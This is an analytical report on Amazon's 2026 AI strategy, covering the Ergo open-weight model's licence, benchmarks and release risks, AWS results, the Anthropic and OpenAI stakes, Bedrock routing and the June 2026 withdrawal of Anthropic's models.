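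Wood told Fried that Amazon saw a gap in the market for a capable open-weight model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization", since many of the leading ones are Chinese. AWS said customers had asked for such a model (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Nvidia, Meta and several startups also offer American open-weight models.

Under Ergo's licence, companies can use the model commercially, change it, and redistribute or sell it without paying Amazon. The main exception is that a firm hosting models for others needs a separate contract with Amazon if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million in twelve months. KIberblick points out that a large group selling access to a model as a sideline would easily pass this limit. Microsoft and Google, Amazon's largest competitors, would certainly exceed it, so they would need Amazon's agreement to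 sell access to Ergo.

The exception has not kept all competitors away. ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers of Ergo, including Bedrock, two days after the release. One of them, InferenceNet, charged 10% less than Amazon. When Amazon gives a model away, it can earn money from it only if customers prefer to run it on AWS, because they already have an account there or because Amazon's chips run it faster.

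### Amazon's tests of Ergo

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with twelve other models on twelve tests. Three of the tests are Amazon's own, and the other nine are public. Amazon ran most of the public tests itself, on rivals' models as well as Ergo, and took the remaining scores from independent leaderboards.

Amazon took the tasks for its internal tests from its own businesses, from retail to chip design, and kept them out of Ergo's training data. This meets half of Prasad's demand for a fair test. When test questions are public, a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model may score well because it has seen the answers. For this reason, Amazon considers its private tasks the most objective measure of how Ergo will do on customers' problems.

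The table shows half the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is Ergo's strongest open-weight rival. OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic makes Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The scores in the first four rows are the percentage of tasks each model solved on its first attempt.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
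| AI SWE (Amazon's internal software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 44.9 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE (public, software) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, software) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA (public, office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 76.4 |

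At re:Invent, DeSantis said that Ergo was close to the newest closed models, though "not quite as good". *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) also quotes him as saying it was ahead of the best models of a few months earlier. Amazon's figures support the second claim well. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on all twelve tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on eleven.

Whether the first claim holds depends on the test. On DeepSWE, Ergo was one point behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the very long tasks, Fable 5.2 solved three and a half times as many as Ergo.

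DeepSWE no longer separates good models very well. Eight of the thirteen models scored between 67 and 78, including GPT-5.5, which did far worse than the newer closed models on almost everything else. The test is public, so some of the bunching could also come from models having seen similar problems in training.

Long tasks, by contrast, magnify small differences between models. If one model gets 99% of its steps right and another 99.8%, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the task, they succeed on 82% and 96% of 20-step tasks but on only 13% and 67% of 200-step tasks. This arithmetic is too simple, because real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but a model that is better at doing so also gains most on long tasks. Amazon is selling Ergo for long tasks that need no supervision, so the gap on those tasks matters more to its customers than the near tie on DeepSWE.

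Among open-weight models, Ergo came first on all three of Amazon's internal tests but on only one of the nine public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on the other eight. Amazon would presumably say that private tests are harder to game. FMR, which built both the model and the internal tests, may also have made Ergo especially good at the kind of work Amazon does, even if it kept the exact tasks out of the training data. If so, customers whose software resembles Amazon's could benefit, while others may find that Kimi works better.

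Amazon found that Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per internal software task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. Ergo was much faster but only about 10% cheaper. DeSantis had described its price as "a fraction of the cost of models of similar capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with this result if Kimi is such a model.

The comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, and all models from Google and DeepSeek. The gap between Ergo and the best available models may therefore be larger than the table shows.

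### Independent rankings

Ergo scores 38 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, according to KIberblick, which took Kimi's score from The Register. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns a quarter of the index score to general tests, which include factual questions and a measure of how often a model invents an answer when it lacks the correct one. A model built for programming may lose points there. This probably doesn't explain the whole nine-point gap, since Kimi also beat Ergo on most of the public tests that Amazon chose.

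Ergo did better on the Agent Arena Index, which combines users' experience with task results from millions of sessions. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo came fourth among open-weight models and first among American ones, though only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines Lab. It came 32nd among all models. Its median cost of $0.28 per task was the lowest of any open-weight model, about 40% below the previous low.

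All of these rankings show Ergo as a strong, cheap open-weight model that is well behind the leading closed models. Amazon's claim to have the best American open-weight model has some independent support, but only on agent tasks, where Ergo's lead is small.

### The risks of releasing the weights

In February 2025 Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework. Under the framework, before Amazon releases a very capable model, it must test whether the model could give serious help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with carrying out cyberattacks, and whether it could automate AI research. If a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds, Amazon has promised not to release it without adequate safeguards. Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", so the framework should apply to it.

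Safeguards are much weaker once anyone can download a model. With Claude on Bedrock, Amazon can filter requests, look for abuse and close accounts. The only protection in a downloaded copy of Ergo is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can train away. By the day after the release, people had posted versions of Ergo with the safeguards removed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to KIberblick. The licence prohibits this, but Amazon can't recall downloaded copies.

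According to the licence, Amazon did not design or test Ergo for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and companies that use it this way do so at their own risk. For important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, the licence requires human oversight, testing and a notice to the people using the application.

How much danger Ergo adds depends on what people could already download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which does better on most of the public tests, was already available to anyone who wanted a capable model without the risk of its owner cutting off their access. Ergo could still add danger if it were unusually good at something harmful. The twelve tests in Amazon's comparison offer little evidence about that, because they measure useful work, not help with weapons or attacks. The test closest to any of the framework's concerns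 is FrontierML, which covers machine learning. Ergo scored 24.5 on it, and Opus 5.5 scored 57.5.

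## 2026: how the bet is paying, and whether Amazon wants to lead

Ergo came out too late to affect Amazon's latest published results, which cover the third quarter of 2026. AWS's sales that quarter rose 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion, the fastest growth in nearly five years, and its operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Amazon (2026) also reported that Bedrock had processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, and that Fortune 500 companies had spent nearly seven times as much on it.

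This growth is expensive. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and that Jassy expects "meaningfully more" in 2027. Amazon's free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment) fell to minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier.

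Jassy answers that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Bishop's *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (2026). That would almost double its sales in two years. Amazon's shares fell more than 6% after the results, but *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (ABC News, 2026) links the fall to investors' focus on the core business, so it doesn't clearly show what they think of the AI spending.

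### How much of this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

Strong results for AWS don't prove that customers want a choice of models. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent AWS servers to train their models and to answer their own users, and they would do so even if Bedrock sold only one model. Jassy said inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, but that may include revenue from running ChatGPT and Claude for people who have never used Bedrock.

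At the end of September, AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in services that customers had contracted to buy but AWS had not yet delivered. Jassy called it diversified, according to the translated transcript in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two developers, which would be about 43% of the backlog. The true share could be lower, because the $248 billion includes computing the developers have already used, or higher, because Amazon signed another agreement with OpenAI during the quarter and did not give its value.

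AWS's backlog rose from $364 billion at the end of March (Tunguz, 2026) to $496 billion at the end of June (Chen, 2026). Anthropic's commitment of at least $110 billion, signed in April, could explain most of that increase. The backlog grew by another $82 billion in the third quarter, when AWS also signed agreements with Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and many others. Jassy's description therefore seems to fit the latest increase better than the backlog as a whole.

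AWS will receive this money only if the developers can keep paying. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised to pay for years of computing while its own customers can leave at any time. OpenAI's part of the backlog is harder to judge, because most of its computing contracts have no published cancellation terms.

Amazon doesn't break down Bedrock's growth by model developer, but Claude clearly accounts for much of it. More than 100,000 customers were building with Claude on AWS by April, according to Anthropic (2026). EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The 2026 share is about $7.8 billion, spent through Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined.

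These sales may be very profitable for Amazon. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that AWS's operating margin rose by 2.13 percentage points in the first quarter, mainly because customers spent more on Claude through Bedrock. The selling fees alone look too small to have had that effect. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about 16 cents for each dollar of sales through their clouds in 2025, as 龙 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. At that rate, the $7.8 billion would have produced about $1.2 billion in fees, which would be 4% of AWS's operating profit for the half-year even if Amazon had received all of it.

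Both findings can be right. Amazon also profits from the servers that run Claude. If it receives half of Anthropic's gross profit on Bedrock, as The Information reported, its fee rises whenever Claude becomes cheaper to run. But SemiAnalysis's figure comes from its own financial model, and Amazon has not confirmed it.

OpenAI's contribution to Bedrock is more recent. The third quarter was the first full quarter with OpenAI's main models, and Jassy said their use was growing fast. This is some evidence for Amazon's strategy of selling many models, because customers started using these as soon as Amazon could sell them. It would be better evidence if Amazon said how many of those customers were new and how many had moved from Claude.

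### Profits on the Anthropic shares

Amazon's stake in Anthropic has affected its reported profit much more than selling Claude has. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS operating profit | 14.2 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Pre-tax investment gains, mainly Anthropic | 16.8 | 53.4 | No comparable gain |
| Amazon's net profit | 30.3 | 62.6 | 20.7 |

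When Anthropic sells shares to new investors at a higher price, Amazon raises the value of similar shares in its accounts and records the increase as profit. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, when Anthropic's valuation more than doubled. Amazon's net profit fell by two-thirds in the third quarter, even though its operating profit rose from $27.5 billion to $28.1 billion.

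Amazon can't spend these gains on data centres unless it sells the shares, and it would have to record a loss if their price fell far enough. The gains show that the first investments were very good, but they are weaker evidence for hedging between the two developers, because nearly all of them have so far come from one.

The third quarter was a small test of Amazon's hedge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic "struggled in Q3 relative to OpenAI and others" and partly blames dissatisfaction with several Claude models. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in those three months. AWS's growth sped up in the same quarter, but this is weak evidence of how Amazon would fare if one of its partners declined.

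### Jassy's forecast

On the results call in October 2026, Jassy predicted that within two to three years, six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95% of workloads. Some would be better at reasoning or coding, and others would be faster or cheaper. He expected most customers to use several models, often within one application. He also said Bedrock could become as large as EC2, AWS's server rental service.

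As an analogy, he pointed to TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models, which was once expected to dominate but is now much smaller than its rival PyTorch. The example shows that an early leader can lose, but not that many products will share the market, because PyTorch became the new leader. Jassy said on the same call that the vast majority of developers now use PyTorch.

Models may not follow the same pattern as frameworks. Developers gain from using the same framework as everyone else because they can share code, but an insurer gains much less from using the same model as other insurers. Databases may be a better comparison for Jassy's purposes, since large companies routinely run several kinds for different jobs.

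Most accounts of what customers do come from people with something to sell. In *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026), Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's work with resellers, said that customers pick different models for coding and for business analysis, and that some want speed while others want low costs. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions moves customers' AI work to AWS, said that most models had become smart enough for the choice between them to be a business decision. Copie has built "a whole other business" on these moves, so customers are evidently willing to pay to switch, which is more persuasive than his opinion of the models.

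Even if Jassy is right about 95% of workloads, the remaining 5% could be worth more than the other 95%. Suppose a company has 95 easy tasks that cost one cent each and five hard tasks that cost a dollar each. It spends 95 cents on the easy tasks and $5 on the hard ones, so 84% of its money goes to models that can do the hard work. These prices are invented, but Amazon's tests on very long tasks did find large differences between models on hard work.

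OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed 89%, by value, of the computing contracts that AIStockWire tracks. This suggests that suppliers and investors expect the two to take much of the market, although the figure largely leaves out Google, which builds data centres for its own models. If the most valuable work goes to one or two leaders, Bedrock would still do well by selling both, but its other hundred models would matter less than Jassy expects.

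His forecast is hard to check because it depends on the workloads companies have at the time. Today's models could probably do most of what companies asked of AI in 2023, but companies now ask much more of it.

### Sending each request to a different model

In December 2026 AWS announced that Bedrock Gateway will offer "smart routing", in which software picks a model for each request. This is separate from the router inside Ergo. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reports that AWS introduced it because agents were driving up customers' bills, and that AWS says not every task needs a frontier model. Administrators can also choose which models each group of employees may use, give researchers a higher spending limit than accountants, and block further use once a group reaches its limit.

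For example, suppose that an insurer sends Bedrock 100,000 questions a month, each with 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At Ergo's price on Bedrock ($1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens), each question costs 0.55 cents, or $550 a month in total. Suppose also that a leading closed model costs exactly ten times as much, which is an invented price. The insurer's monthly bill would be:

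- $5,500 if the closed model answers everything.
- $1,540 if the router sends the easiest 80% to Ergo, which costs $440, and the rest to the closed model, which costs $1,100.

Routing saves $3,960, or 72%. But suppose on 2% of its 80,000 questions, Ergo makes a mistake that the closed model would have avoided, and an employee earning $30 an hour needs five minutes to correct each one. Those 1,600 mistakes would cost $4,000, slightly more than the insurer saved. Routing therefore saves money only if the router is good at recognising hard questions, or if mistakes are cheap. The insurer has to test this on its own questions, much as it would before switching models entirely.

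Routing also gives Amazon more influence over which developer gets the business. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how they allocate computing and promote products. Amazon has a reason to favour Ergo because it doesn't have to share Ergo's revenue. Customers can partly protect themselves by choosing which models the gateway may use.

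### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For 19 days, companies that had built products on either model had to use something else.

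Bedrock gave them more options than it would have a few months earlier. They could go back to an older Claude model, which would probably require the fewest changes to their prompts. They could also switch to one of OpenAI's models without leaving AWS, since Bedrock had been selling those models since 28 April.

A company that had already tested a second model could probably have switched within hours. Others would have needed to rewrite their prompts and check the answers, and might have finished just as Anthropic's models came back. So Bedrock mainly protected customers who had prepared to switch in advance.

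Amazon's hedge is also weakened because both of its main partners are subject to the same government. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so customers leaving Claude could not count on getting OpenAI's newest model either. Open-weight models give more protection, since nobody can withdraw a copy a company has already downloaded. But Ergo did not exist in June, so companies that wanted to avoid Chinese models had fewer good options.

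The withdrawal did no obvious harm to AWS, whose sales grew by 37% in the second quarter and 39% in the third. That isn't strong evidence for the hedge, because other customers may have taken any capacity that became free. Jassy said in July that Amazon could not meet all the demand it had for 2026 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*).

### Whether Amazon wants to lead

Amazon says large models remain among its most important projects, and DeSantis hopes the company will be "in the conversation" about leading ones. Neither statement commits Amazon to building the best model. Amazon reportedly decided in July to wind down most of Nova, which looked like a retreat even from DeSantis's modest aim because the company was also cutting jobs in its AGI division.

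Ergo is the best evidence against the view that Amazon is leaving the field. Amazon moved people and money to FMR and had a much better model about four months later. But Ergo can't process images, and it is well behind the leading closed models. Amazon did pull back from building a full range of models to a narrower effort in programming and agents.

Jason Anderson, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, that Amazon had to step backwards before it could move forwards. He thinks the company has chosen to compete on cost and efficiency, and much of what it has done fits this view. Ergo had the lowest median cost of any open-weight model on the Agent Arena Index, and Amazon promotes Trainium largely on price. Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside AWS from late 2027, so it evidently thinks cheap chips can be a business in themselves.

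Low cost is a less secure advantage for a model whose weights are public, because competitors can download the model and sell access to it themselves. At least one other provider already undercuts Amazon's price for Ergo, and the model was only slightly cheaper per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro in Amazon's own tests. Amazon's cost advantage probably has to come from its chips and data centres.

Mike Gualtieri, of the research firm Forrester, sees Ergo as a familiar Amazon tactic. The company often makes its own version of something it already sells for others, and Ergo lets it offer customers an open-weight model that isn't Chinese. Gualtieri said that Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". The test results support him. Amazon could reply that it doesn't need to overtake anyone, because customers who prefer Claude or Kimi can buy those through Bedrock too.

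Others think Amazon has been hurt by its late start. Herrera writes that it has seemed "stuck on the sidelines" of model development and that its AI strategy has lacked focus. Tunguz notes that in the second quarter AWS had the smallest backlog of the three big cloud companies ($496 billion, against Microsoft's $678 billion and Google's $514 billion), although he describes AWS as the largest pure cloud business. He explains the smaller backlog by Amazon's later arrival to the big contracts with AI developers. Amazon also bought its OpenAI shares after investors had already valued OpenAI at $730 billion.

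The charge is fair for OpenAI but not for Anthropic, in which Amazon invested early and at a far lower price. A smaller backlog can also be healthier if it depends less on a single developer, and Tunguz says a substantial share of Microsoft's comes from OpenAI. ABI Research (2026), a technology research firm, judged that the February deal with OpenAI made AWS "much more competitive" in AI infrastructure than two years before. Its reasons included AWS's exclusive rights to distribute Frontier and a head start with the Stateful Runtime Environment. AWS still has the exclusive rights, but the head start matters less now that Bedrock can sell OpenAI's models directly.

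One can also argue that Amazon must own a leading model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are the two best reasons to use Bedrock, but Amazon's competitors sell them too. Both companies also compete with Amazon for business customers, and they keep most of what remains of each sale after computing costs and fees. Google owns a leading model, Gemini, and its cloud sales recently grew by 103%, according to the trade publication CRN. That is more than twice as fast as AWS, though from a smaller base.

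Google's growth doesn't settle whether Amazon needs a leading model, because Google also rents its own chips to other developers, including Anthropic, and CRN's headline credits "extraordinary demand" for those chips. Owning the best model is also hard to rely on. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI within a single quarter, and Amazon spent years on Titan and Nova without catching either company. If Jassy's forecast is right, customers will have six or more good models to choose from, and Amazon can do without a leading one of its own. But if the hardest work keeps going to one or two developers, they will be well placed to demand better terms from Amazon, and Ergo is not yet good enough for Amazon to refuse them.
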